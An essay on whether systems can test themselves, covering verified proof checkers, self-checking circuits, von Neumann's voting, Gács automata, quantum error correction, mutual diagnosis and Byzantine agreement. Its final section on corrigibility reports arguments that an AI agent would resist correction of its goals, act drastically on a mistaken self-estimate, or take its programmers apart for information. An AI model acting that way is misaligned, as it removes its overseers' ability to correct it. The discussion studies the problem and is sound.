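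The proof is meant to show that, in this model, the checker eventually stops on any input, and that if it signals success, the file of theorems is well formed and every theorem in it is provable. A checker that rejected everything would meet both conditions, so, as Carneiro notes, someone also has to run the checker and see it succeed.

Carneiro's code repository for *Metamath Zero*, under the username digama0, has a complete statement of the correctness theorem, but proving it was still a future goal in mid-2026.

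Even a finished proof would leave several things to trust. The operating system must load the checker correctly and keep other programs out of its memory. The screen must show the file of theorems accurately, and the reader must understand it. The model must describe the processor correctly, and the particular chip that runs the checker must behave as the model predicts.

The last of these matters most for self-testing. The signal for success is zero, and the proof guarantees that a processor obeying the model will never produce it for a false theorem. A faulty processor does not obey the model. If the fault clears the wrong register just as the program ends, the result may be zero, and the user will see a pass. STAR's engineers, by contrast, had made sure that a word of zeros counted as an error.

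Even if the proof extended to the hardware design, the chip itself would still have to be trusted. The CakeML project, which developed a compiler with a proof of correctness, has also formalised the hardware of an open processor design. That can rule out mistakes in the design, but a chip built perfectly to a correct design can still wear out or have a bit flipped by radiation.

Carneiro's checker reduces some of this risk by being fast, though speed doesn't help against a permanent fault. It checked a library of more than 34,000 proofs in about 195 milliseconds, while some other systems take over an hour to process their standard libraries. He calls the comparison unfair because the libraries differ. But if transient faults arrive at a steady rate, an hour-long run is exposed to about 18,000 times as many as a 195-millisecond run. He also thinks transient faults are usually negligible.

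Another advantage of a small core is that it seldom has to change. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes new software based on Metamath Zero in which a user can add a whole proof system by declaring its symbols and axioms, without altering the trusted code. The software can also run in a web browser, but users then have to trust the browser as well.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification*, a 1988 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory. In the abstract, he distinguishes two meanings of "program". The word can mean an algorithm, which is a logical structure, or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Mathematicians can prove things about algorithms, but a physical machine is a system of causes and effects, and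 only experience can show how it behaves.

In a letter that the magazine printed in March 1989 as *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field did not claim to give an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. They added that he had ignored a large body of work applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that leading figures such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised certainty. He also argued that compilers and hardware were physical things too, so no proof that applied to them could be conclusive, since conclusive proofs applied only to abstract structures. He denied having called verification useless, and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

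The two sides were closer than their tone suggests on the point that matters for self-testing, since neither thought a proof could guarantee what a physical processor would do.

Peter Ladkin (2019) offered a quicker refutation in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and Ladkin observed that if the specification is always true, a single step of logic proves that a real program on real hardware meets it. This shows that verifying a physical program is not strictly impossible, but it works only because the specification rules nothing out. A useful specification, such as "never report success for a false theorem", rules out some of the things a faulty chip can do.

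Paulson (2025) gives a better reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Nobody rejects physics because a model might fail to match the world. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary. He points out that the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the kernel does what its users expect.

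Paulson's comparison needs qualifying because a computer testing its own processor cannot use a separate instrument, as a physicist checking a model can. Not everyone thinks the field has answered Fetzer's objection. After reading about a large verification project, the blogger egdaylight wrote that most researchers had never taken it seriously.

Fetzer's distinction between algorithms and machines is sound, and a proof cannot replace a test of the hardware, but it can greatly reduce what is left to test. Paulson compares an unproved program to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. No practical amount of test driving would rule that out, whereas a proof covers every input. Once a program has been proved, the main technical question is whether the processor follows its instruction set, and the answer applies to every verified program that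 runs on it. That question is still hard, and the Google core that garbled its encryption would also have garbled the output of a perfectly verified encryption program.

### How much a smaller core helps

A small core suffers fewer random physical faults, roughly in proportion to its size. If defects are spread evenly over a chip and the core takes up one per cent of the area, about one per cent of the defects will fall in it. A small core is also easier to shield and to copy, as the TARP was. It helps against design faults mainly because a person can read and understand all of it, which is why Carneiro put so much effort into saving lines.

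Shrinking the core makes a fault inside it less likely, but does less to protect it from outside faults such as overheating or a power failure. STAR's engineers gave each unit its own switched power supply partly to isolate severe failures. Without this kind of separation, a smaller core is still exposed to the causes of failure it shares with the rest of the system.

The work must also be easy for a small core to check. STAR's words carried four extra bits that revealed most errors, and Metamath Zero's proof files spell out every step so that the checker never has to search for one. Many computations produce no such evidence, and even checksums were unreliable in the experiments on training language models. If a tester has to redo a system's work, it cannot be much smaller than that system.

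No matter how small the core is, its result is still a physical state of some circuit, and a single wire can get stuck in the state that means "pass". Beyond a certain point, a designer may gain more by making the checker's own faults detectable than by removing more parts.

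## The view that unreliable parts can check one another

A wire stuck at "pass" goes unnoticed because a working checker sends the same signal nearly all the time. If a working checker had to keep changing its signal, a stuck wire would soon be noticed. Engineers have built circuits on this idea since the 1960s. It leads to a more hopeful view of self-testing, in which the tester can be as prone to faults as the part it tests, as long as faults are rare and strike different parts independently. A false pass then requires several faults at once, and designers can make that as unlikely as they want by adding parts.

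### Checkers that reveal their own faults

In 1968 William Carter and Peter Schneider of IBM presented a design for computers that check themselves while they run. Their patent, *Self-Checking Error Checker for Parity Coded Data*, shows the principle in a very small circuit. The checker receives nine bits, including a parity bit that makes the number of 1s odd in every correct word. It splits the bits into groups of five and four. Each group drives one output wire, which carries 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it doesn't. In a correct word exactly one group has an odd number of 1s, so the two wires differ. If a single bit flips, the wires match, which signals an error.

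If one of the checker's output wires sticks at 0, a correct word will eventually arrive that should put a 1 on that wire and a 0 on the other. Both wires then carry 0, and the checker signals an error although the data is correct. With random data this happens on about half of all words, so ordinary traffic tests the checker without a special test program.

The two wires use a two-rail code, in which 01 and 10 are valid and 00 and 11 signal an error. D. A. Anderson worked out what such a checker has to achieve in his doctoral thesis, and in 1973 he and Gernot Metze published designs for other codes. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991), in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, define two properties relative to a specified list of faults. A circuit is fault-secure if no fault on the list can make it turn a correct input into a wrong but valid output. It is self-testing if, for every fault on the list,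 at least one correct input produces an invalid output. A circuit with both properties is totally self-checking, and AT&T used such circuits widely in the processors of its telephone exchanges.

A computer has many signals to check, so designers combine them two pairs at a time. Call the wires of one pair *a* and *a*′ and those of the other *b* and *b*′. A standard checker has two outputs:

*f* = (*a* and *b*) or (*a*′ and *b*′)

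*g* = (*a* and *b*′) or (*a*′ and *b*).

The outputs are themselves a two-rail pair, so they can feed another checker of the same kind. A tree of these checkers reduces any number of pairs to one. The table shows what happens when the wire *f* sticks at 1.

| First pair | Second pair | Sound checker (*f*, *g*) | Checker with *f* stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 11, alarm |
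| 10 | 01 | 01 | 11, alarm |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 00, an error | 01 | 00, alarm | 10, false pass |

The last row is dangerous because the checker passes the first error in the data if it arrives before the stuck wire has caused an alarm. Designers therefore assume that faults come one at a time, with enough ordinary traffic in between to expose each one. This assumption is often reasonable. Some faults inside the checker show up on only one of the four correct combinations, but if the four are equally common and come in random order, such a fault has about three chances in ten trillion of going undetected for 100 steps, which take a modern processor well under a microsecond.

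Real traffic can be much less varied. If the two pairs always carry the same value, only the first and fourth rows of the table occur, the output is always 10, and a wire *f* stuck at 1 never causes an alarm. When an error later arrives, the stuck wire can hide it. Ozguner's *Design of totally self-checking embedded two-rail code checkers* (1991) deals with checkers that receive only some of the possible inputs. In some cases, no tree of two-rail checkers would receive varied enough inputs to test itself, though other arrangements would. *Low cost and high speed embedded two-rail code checker* (Omana, Rossi and Metra, 2005) describes a checker that needs only two different inputs.

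The guarantee also covers only the faults on the list. The usual list contains single wires stuck at 0 or 1, and sometimes several wires stuck at the same value. It omits a fault that holds *f* at 1 and *g* at 0 together, which would look valid forever. If a later circuit combines the two wires into a single alarm wire, that wire can stick at "no alarm", which is the problem the code was meant to solve.

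Parts of a single unit can also check one another. Repeating a calculation misses an error that comes out the same each time, so Iyer and colleagues describe shifting the numbers before the second run, so that a different part of the circuit handles each digit. Suppose an adder always drops the 4 from its answer. For 2 + 3, it gives 1 instead of 5, which is 101 in binary. For the second run, the machine shifts both numbers two places to the left, making them 8 and 12. The right answer is now 20, or 10100 in binary, but the adder drops the 4 again and gives 16. Shifting that back gives 4, which doesn't match the first result of 1. The mismatch exposes the fault, though it doesn't repair it, because a working part of the adder handled the digit that the faulty part dropped in the first run.

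### Von Neumann's unreliable voters

A single voter is a weak point, as the power switches were in STAR. Iyer and colleagues note that designers often use three voters instead and pass three separate answers to the next stage. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out the limits of this approach in lectures at Caltech in January 1952. The lectures were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. In his circuits, every part sometimes fails, including the voters.

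He began with what happens if nothing corrects the errors. A simple memory keeps one bit by sending it round a loop, and on each trip the bit flips with probability *e*. If the bit starts out right, the probability that it is still right after *s* trips is

1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)<sup>*s*</sup>/2.

With *e* at 1 per cent, this falls to about 57 per cent after 100 trips and approaches 50 per cent in the long run. A self-model stored in such a memory would become worthless even if no part broke permanently.

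To restore a bit, von Neumann ran three copies of a circuit and sent their outputs to a majority gate, whose output matches at least two of its three inputs. Suppose that each input is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others, and that the gate itself errs with probability *e*. As with STAR's three copies, the majority is wrong with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. Adding the two cases gives

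*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³).

If *e* is 1 per cent and the inputs are wrong 10 per cent of the time, one vote cuts the error to 3.7 per cent. Three such outputs can feed another majority gate, and so on. The error falls to 1.4 per cent, then 1.06, and levels off near 1.03.

The output's error rate cannot fall below 1 per cent, because the last gate errs that often even when all its inputs are right. If a machine outputs its result on a single wire, the result is never more reliable than the gate driving that wire, however many votes came before.

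Voting also works only if the gates are reliable enough. Suppose a majority gate takes three inputs, each right with probability 1/2 + *x*, where *x* is tiny. A perfect gate would raise this advantage over a coin toss to about 1.5*x*, and a gate that errs with probability *e* multiplies the result by 1 − 2*e*. The output is better than the inputs only if 1.5(1 − 2*e*) exceeds 1, so *e* must be less than one sixth. Above that threshold, each vote adds more error than it removes. With *e* at 20 per cent, an input error of 10 per cent grows to 22 per cent after one vote, then 27, then 31, and keeps climbing towards 50 per cent.

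The limit of one sixth applies in the most favourable case, where the three inputs should all agree and err independently. When a gate combines different signals, its inputs' errors can add up. Von Neumann's method for making any circuit reliable includes steps of both kinds, so it requires gates that err less than 0.73 per cent of the time, though he thought a more elaborate version could tolerate a higher error rate. The method also needed far too many gates to be practical, because it roughly tripled their number for every step in the calculation. He estimated that a calculation of 160 steps would multiply the number of gates by somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

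His other method removes the floor. It replaces every wire with a bundle of *N* wires, and every gate with a group of gates that work on those wires in parallel. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, another layer of gates shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which brings the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires carry a signal. No single gate decides the outcome, so a big enough bundle can make malfunctions as rare as the designer likes, provided that gates err less than about 1.07 per cent of the time.

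The bundles have to be large. With gates that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, and one of 10,000 wires only a few times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time, but thought it might suit the much smaller components of the human nervous system.

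A self-test keeps this gain in reliability only if the response to its verdict is also spread across many small switches, so that the response still works when a few of them fail. If a bundle of 10,000 wires ends in one switch that cuts the power to a bad unit, the self-test can be no more reliable than that switch, as in STAR.

All these figures assume that each gate misfires independently of everything else. Von Neumann chose this assumption because it was the simplest, but he thought it more realistic that malfunctions would depend on one another and on the state of the network. Late in the lectures he also acknowledged that a gate's error rate could vary with its inputs, its history and its surroundings. Feedback can make errors persist even when the faults are independent. In his example, a circuit fires on every second beat, and a single missed beat shifts its rhythm until the next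 mistake. Connecting many such circuits in a bundle helps only if the shuffling mixes their signals. He proposed a plausible way to shuffle them but did not prove that it worked.

In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch writes that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired, and still think, speak and walk. Whiskey affects all the neurons together, so a majority vote among them offers no protection. McCulloch looked instead for networks that would keep computing the same function when every threshold shifted at once. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he adds that von Neumann was unhappy with his own result because it required better neurons than a real brain could be expected to have.

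In 1948, von Neumann criticised theories of computation that leave out error. The introduction to the lectures suggests that he had not changed his mind. It treats error as an essential part of how a machine works, and calls the treatment in the lectures unsatisfactory because it falls short of a physical theory of error. One commenter in *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a LessWrong discussion, guessed instead that he later dropped the criticism, since his construction makes errors rare enough to ignore.

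### Cells that restore one another

Von Neumann's construction wires each circuit for a particular task. The computer scientist Péter Gács asked whether identical cells, all following the same simple rule, could preserve information even if faults could occur in any of them at any time. Gács (1986) points out that information in such a machine decays, so something has to keep restoring it. In *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (1989), he argued that a machine that works on one thing at a time cannot keep restoring information unless its designer exempts some part of it from faults.

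In a long calculation, every part of the machine has to help correct faults all the time. Gács explains in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that running two computers and comparing them occasionally is not enough, because both will probably suffer faults between comparisons.

The hardest case is a single row of cells, in which each cell updates its state by looking at itself and its two neighbours. If every cell should contain 0 but a chance cluster of faults leaves a run of 1s, a cell at the edge of the run has 0s on one side and 1s on the other. When the run is long enough, a vote among neighbours cannot determine which side is wrong. Many researchers once believed that no rule for a single row could preserve even one bit against constant noise, a claim known as the positive rates conjecture.

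Gács disproved it with a hierarchy of simulated cells. His rule groups the cells into colonies, and each cell stores its own address within its colony. Over a fixed number of steps, the colony uses the information spread across its members to correct individual cells, and it also simulates one step of a single, larger cell. These larger cells form colonies too, which simulate still larger cells, and so on. An island too big for one colony to repair is a small fault at some higher level, where neighbouring colonies can correct it.

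Each level is much more reliable than the one below. Roughly speaking, a simulated cell suffers damage only if two separate instances of damage occur close together in the level below, so a damage probability of *ε* becomes about *ε*². If *ε* were one in a million, the probability would be about one in a trillion at the next level and about one in a trillion trillion at the level above that.

The colonies, addresses and simulated cells exist only as states of the bottom row, so faults can strike them too. In that sense, the system's structure constantly repairs the system's own description of it. When the damage is too great to correct, the rule erases the broken colony and rebuilds it from its neighbours. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) calls this self-regeneration through self-simulation.

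According to the theorem, there is a rule and a noise level above zero for which every cell in an infinite row has, at every moment, more than a two-thirds chance of showing the row's starting value. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* describes the row as stable against any amount of noise, which is too strong, because the noise has to be small. The row also has to be infinite, because every finite row eventually loses its starting value, though this may take an extremely long time.

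Gács assumes less than full independence between faults. For any *k* cells at a given step, the chance that all of them break the rule must be at most *ε*<sup>*k*</sup>, whatever has happened before. Within that limit the faults can follow any pattern, even one an adversary chose to do the most harm. A power dip that makes a thousand cells break the rule together would violate the condition unless its chance of happening at that step was at most *ε*<sup>1000</sup>.

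However, the scheme relies on each cell's rule never failing. The paper assumes that faults "change the local state but not the local transition function". A cell may depart from its rule at one step, but the rule is intact at the next. In a real machine, circuits in each cell would implement the rule, and a broken connection there would be a permanent fault. The theorem doesn't cover permanent faults or design faults. The rule is therefore a trusted core, with millions of copies spread through the machine instead of one in a single place. In 1989 Gács expected many of his techniques to work for permanent faults as well.

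Heat is another limit, because correcting an error is irreversible and gives off heat, and every cell has to do it repeatedly. Gács earlier designed a simpler scheme for a three-dimensional block of cells, but he points out that nobody could build it to arbitrary size, because each cell would need its own path for carrying heat out of the block.

Tempesti, Mange and colleagues (2007), engineers in Switzerland and Britain, tried a more practical approach to permanent faults. *Self-Replicating Hardware for Reliability* describes a grid of small processors modelled on the cells of an animal. Each cell holds the program for the entire machine and determines which part to run from its neighbours' coordinates. When a cell's built-in self-test finds a fault, the cell sends a signal that switches off its whole column. The work of that column and those to its right then moves one column to the right,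 using a spare at the end. The group tested this on real hardware with several small applications.

Every cell carries the full description of the machine, so the machine can lose any one copy and still have the others. But a faulty cell has to send the signal that removes it. If the fault also disables that signal, the cell's column stays in service, and the neighbouring columns take their coordinates from it.

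### Quantum error correction

The most demanding experiments of this kind use quantum computers, whose parts fail far more often than transistors. A quantum computer stores information in qubits. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024), the best large devices had only recently reached error rates of about one in a thousand for operations on pairs of qubits, whereas many applications need rates below one in ten billion. Reading a qubit directly also destroys the information in it, so a quantum computer cannot check its data for errors by reading it directly.

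Google used the surface code, which spreads one logical qubit, the unit that a program would use, over a square grid of data qubits. Between them sit measure qubits, each of which gives the parity (even or odd) of up to four neighbouring data qubits. These readings reveal errors without revealing the data. The measure qubits and the operations that connect them are as unreliable as everything else, but measurement errors leave a different trace from data errors. If a data qubit flips, the readings around it change and stay changed, whereas a measure qubit that gives one wrong reading then returns to its earlier value. A program called a decoder works out which errors most likely produced the whole record of readings.

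The size of the grid sets the code's distance *d*, and a grid of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 qubits. If each physical operation fails with probability *p*, the error rate of the logical qubit is roughly proportional to

(*p* / *p*<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(*d* + 1)/2</sup>,

where *p*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold. The exponent is the number of separate errors that it takes to mislead the decoder, which is four for a distance of 7. Below the threshold, each increase in size multiplies the logical error by a number smaller than one. Above it, each increase makes matters worse, because the added qubits bring in more errors than they help to correct.

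In simulations, the threshold is around 1 per cent. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) finds it at about 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. At a physical error rate of 0.5 per cent, a distance-17 code had about one fifteenth the logical error rate of a distance-3 code. Once the physical error rate passed about 3 per cent, codes of every size approached a logical error rate of one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann found the same result above an error rate of one sixth. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026), which simulates a different family of codes, places the threshold near 1 per cent and notes that encoding does harm above it.

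Experiments have only recently reached the point where larger codes reduce errors. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (Google Quantum AI, 2022) reported an error rate of 2.914 per cent per cycle for a distance-5 code, barely better than the 3.028 per cent for smaller distance-3 codes. Two years later, each increase of two in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, and a distance-7 code using 101 qubits reached 0.143 per cent per cycle. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. About one check in twelve detected an error in each cycle, so the machine preserved information even though errors occurred constantly in its parts.

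*An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025) treats this as experimental confirmation of the threshold theorem for superconducting hardware, but notes that practical algorithms need error rates several orders of magnitude lower. Google estimated that reaching one logical error per million cycles would require a distance-27 code, with 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. Better parts would help more than additional ones, since halving the physical error rate would reduce that code's logical error rate by a factor of about 10,000.

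These projections assume that errors are independent, and the experiment tested that too. One source of shared errors is leakage, in which a qubit enters a state outside the two it should use and can then disturb its neighbours. When the researchers added a step to remove leakage, the checks detected only 12 per cent fewer errors, but the benefit of a larger code rose by 35 per cent. A system that judges its own health only by its error count can therefore underestimate a problem like leakage, because the count does not show how far errors occur together.

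To look for rarer errors, the team used a simpler code that guards against only one type of error at a time and reaches very low error rates with few qubits. In 2022, a single high-energy event had limited a code of this kind to 1.7 errors per million rounds, ten times the rate without that event. The company later estimated that such events occurred about once every ten seconds, and changed the design of the chip's junctions to resist them. On the newer chip, the error rate kept falling as the code grew, until it levelled off at about one error in ten billion cycles.

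Six bursts of errors in five and a half hours of running caused this new floor. Each burst struck a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits, roughly half of those in the code, and faded over several hundred cycles. Google did not know what caused the bursts. Independent errors would almost never have occurred together in such numbers. Enlarging the code had stopped helping because a burst could damage the data and the checks on that data at the same moment. The redesign of the junctions had lowered the floor about ten-thousandfold, which shows that engineers can remove a shared cause once they understand it.

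The rule that every part may be unreliable does not cover the decoder. Google's decoders ran on conventional computers. In the real-time experiment, the chip's measurements travelled by Ethernet to a workstation, which kept up with a new cycle every 1.1 microseconds and returned its answer about 63 microseconds after the last cycle. Using a workstation for this is sensible, because its transistors are vastly more reliable than qubits. But a processor with a silent defect could misread an accurate record of errors, and the threshold formula has no term for a fault in the workstation.

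## The view that the test must come from outside

Google's quantum chip relied on a separate workstation to work out its errors. Another view of self-testing requires this separation. A system's report that it is sound should carry no weight, because a broken system can give the same report, so another machine or a person has to do the testing. Parts of one machine may check one another, as von Neumann's circuits did, but no part may check itself.

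### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien gave this view an exact form in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), a University of Illinois report that a journal published the next year. They expected the next generation of computers to consist of single-chip units with several hundred components each. These units would be too small to divide further for diagnosis, but each would be powerful enough to test others.

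In their model, every test ends in a pass or a fail. The result is correct if the testing unit is sound, but a faulty testing unit can give either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests. Someone then uses the full set of results to work out which units are faulty. Researchers still use the model for large networks of processors, as in *The $g$-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025).

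Under these rules, a unit that passes its own test may be sound or faulty, but one that fails must be faulty, because a sound unit always gets the right result. The model therefore justifies ignoring a pass on a self-test, but not a fail.

Three units are enough to find a single fault. Suppose that A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and that at most one of them is faulty. These are all the results that can occur:

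| Faulty unit | A's result on B | B's result on C | C's result on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass | pass | fail |
| A | fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass | pass |
| B | fail | fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | fail |

No two rows have the same results, so the results always identify the faulty unit. It is the unit that receives a fail straight after a pass as you follow the ring. For example, if B passes C and C fails A, then A is faulty. C must be sound, because otherwise B would have passed a faulty unit and would be faulty too, so C's result on A is correct. Only three fails is missing from the table, and that combination would show that at least two units were faulty.

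Two units that test each other can't reliably show which one is faulty. If A is faulty, B will correctly fail A, but A may wrongly fail B, and the same two fails can appear if B is the faulty one. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the faulty unit may keep giving the same wrong result. The sound unit always fails the faulty one, so the tests still reveal a fault, but an engineer who sees two fails won't know which unit to replace.

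The same deadlock sets the general limit. Suppose a system has 2*t* units, of which up to *t* may be faulty. Divide them into two equal groups, and let every unit pass the members of its own group and fail those of the other. Either group could be the faulty one. To identify every fault when there may be up to *t* of them, a system therefore needs at least

2*t* + 1

units. At least *t* others must also test each unit. If fewer did, all of a unit's testers could be faulty, and the results might be the same whether or not that unit was faulty as well. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other.

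Finding two faults at once thus takes five units and ten tests. A ring of five units needs only five tests per round, but finding both faults may take more than one round. Preparata and colleagues showed that when one or two units are faulty, the ring's results always identify at least one faulty unit, so an engineer can repair it and run the tests again.

These guarantees fail badly when there are more faults than the designer allowed for. In the ring of three, suppose A and B are both faulty, A passes B, B fails C, and C correctly fails A. These results match the last row of the table, so the engineer would replace C, the only sound unit.

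Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, list other weaknesses of the original model. It covers only permanent faults. It also assumes that a sound unit detects every fault in the unit it tests, although real tests miss some faults even in a simple processor. A diagnosis is also out of date as soon as it is complete. Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. According to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), Camargo and others allowed sound units to make mistakes while testing.

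In a rival model from 1976, Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini assumed that a faulty unit always fails its test, even when the tester is faulty too. Barborak and colleagues explain that in a long series of checks, at least one result will probably differ from the expected one. If the assumption held for a unit testing itself, a faulty unit would never pass its own test. But the Google core whose decryption undid its own encryption error could have passed any number of round-trip checks.

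### Agreement without a central arbiter

An arbiter has to collect the results and draw the conclusion, and it can fail too. Designers can remove the arbiter by having the units exchange results and reach their own conclusions, but a faulty unit can then send different results to different neighbours.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem in terms of an army whose commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey him.

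Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander said to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander did send two orders, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, so two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. The paper warns readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments and refers them to a rigorous proof.

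A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received and then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least

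3*m* + 1

participants. For one, two or three faults, that means four, seven or ten units, compared with three, five or seven in the diagnosis model. The diagnosis model needs fewer because its arbiter works from a single record of the results.

A faulty part can send conflicting values to different processors even when they are all connected to the same wire. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

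Signatures reduce the number of units needed. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, two lieutenants who compare contradictory signed orders know he is the traitor, so three units can cope with one fault. In a later note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the 1980 paper that introduced the problem, Lamport writes that such signatures only have to withstand random failures, not an intelligent attacker, which makes them much easier to build than true digital signatures. He thinks most people have missed this and use more processors than they need.

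According to Lamport, people generally assumed before the 1980 paper that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. In 1997 a former Boeing employee told him that he had come across the research in 1986, and that the company's passenger-plane builders had learned of the problem because of it. Boeing's teams working on military aircraft and the space station still did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

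### Testing chips from inside and outside

Chip makers can test a chip with external equipment or build the test into the chip. External equipment sends signals to the chip's pins and checks the responses with circuits that the factory knows to be good. A built-in test can reach internal circuits that aren't directly connected to a pin and can run every time the finished product is switched on. But it usually takes up extra space on the chip, and its own circuits may be defective.

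A factory can combine the two by having the chip run the test and send the resulting signature to external equipment, which compares it with the expected value. Because the comparison happens off the chip, no wire on the chip can get stuck at "match".

External tests also miss defects, as Google and Alibaba found. Alibaba's defective processors had left the factory undetected but failed tests that they ran on themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that self-tests provide no evidence, unless the rule applies only when a processor passes.

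Chips can also test one another before they leave the factory, in place of an external tester. A probe normally tests the chips on a silicon wafer one at a time. Huang, Agarwal and Thulasiraman (1998), in *Diagnosis of Clustered Faults and Wafer Testing*, proposed giving neighbouring chips the same task and comparing their results, across the whole wafer in parallel. Neighbours whose results match belong to the same group. In the version they analysed, chips in a group of three or more count as sound, and the rest as faulty.

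Faults tend to cluster on a wafer, so a defective chip is likely to have defective neighbours. In their analysis, this clustering improved the method's accuracy, because the sound chips also cluster and form large groups that agree. Two faulty neighbours seldom give identical wrong answers. The method could correctly classify almost all the chips even when far fewer than half were sound.

This does not contradict the 2*t* + 1 rule. The rule guarantees the right answer even if faulty units give the most misleading results possible, whereas Huang and colleagues accept a small chance of error and assume that faulty chips rarely agree. A mistake in the shared design would break that assumption, because every chip on the wafer could give the same wrong answer.

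### The hard problem of corrigibility

In agent foundations, the view that the test must come from outside applies to an agent's goals and judgement as well as its circuits. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A rational agent would ordinarily have a reason to resist correction, because changing its goals makes it less likely to achieve its current ones.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the problem as building an agent that thinks about itself the way its programmers do. Like them, the agent should recognize that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in designing it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do something drastic without asking. It should even allow that it may have wrongly predicted what the programmers would tell it.

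Giving the agent ordinary uncertainty about its goal does not achieve this. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the agent has understood its goal and −20 if it hasn't. Asking the programmers first subtracts 1 from this value, and they will stop the action if the agent has misunderstood. If *q* is the probability of a misunderstanding, acting at once is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* on average and asking first is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 1, so asking is better whenever *q* is above 5 per cent.

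An agent that puts *q* at 10 per cent will therefore ask. But suppose a design mistake makes the agent calculate *q* as 1 per cent when it is really 50 per cent. It will act at once and average −5, when asking would have given 4. The mistake that made asking important also removed the agent's reason to ask. A fault shared by a part and its tester has much the same effect.

Arbital describes a more extreme case, where the agent knows that the programmers have information about its goal. A sufficiently advanced agent might take them apart to learn everything about them, update its estimates and go ahead. A reader asked whether the agent would still do this if it thought it would lose a billion by missing a small target, or would instead move in small steps until it was more certain. If the loss in the example were a billion instead of 20, the agent would ask whenever it put *q* above one in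 a billion. It would be far more cautious, but its decision would still depend on its own estimate of *q*.

Arbital describes the hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same if aliens or another AI were building the AI. An AI might learn this core by imagining that it was itself prone to errors and was building a second AI, and asking how it would want that AI to behave. But according to Arbital, it is doubtful that anyone could test such a principle well enough to know that it would still work once the AI became much more capable. It suggests using the principle as a second line of defence, alongside more specific safeguards.

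Others have suggested that an agent could check its own judgement by simulating itself working for many imaginary bosses whose wishes it knows. If it was usually wrong in simulated situations like its present one, it would defer to its real boss. This could reveal a bias that the agent would not notice in a single case. But this is still a self-test, and if the agent is mistaken about what people want, the same mistake could distort both the imaginary bosses and its service to the real one.

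A comment in the LessWrong discussion *why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* calls the problem an academic puzzle, because rationality "never goes all the way down" in organisms or AIs. The commenter points out that even toddlers and some animals have simple mechanisms that let others shape their values. If AIs have such mechanisms too, people could correct an AI without first convincing it that it might be flawed, just as an engineer can replace a chip that has passed its self-test. However, a capable agent, unlike a chip, might be able to block the mechanism.

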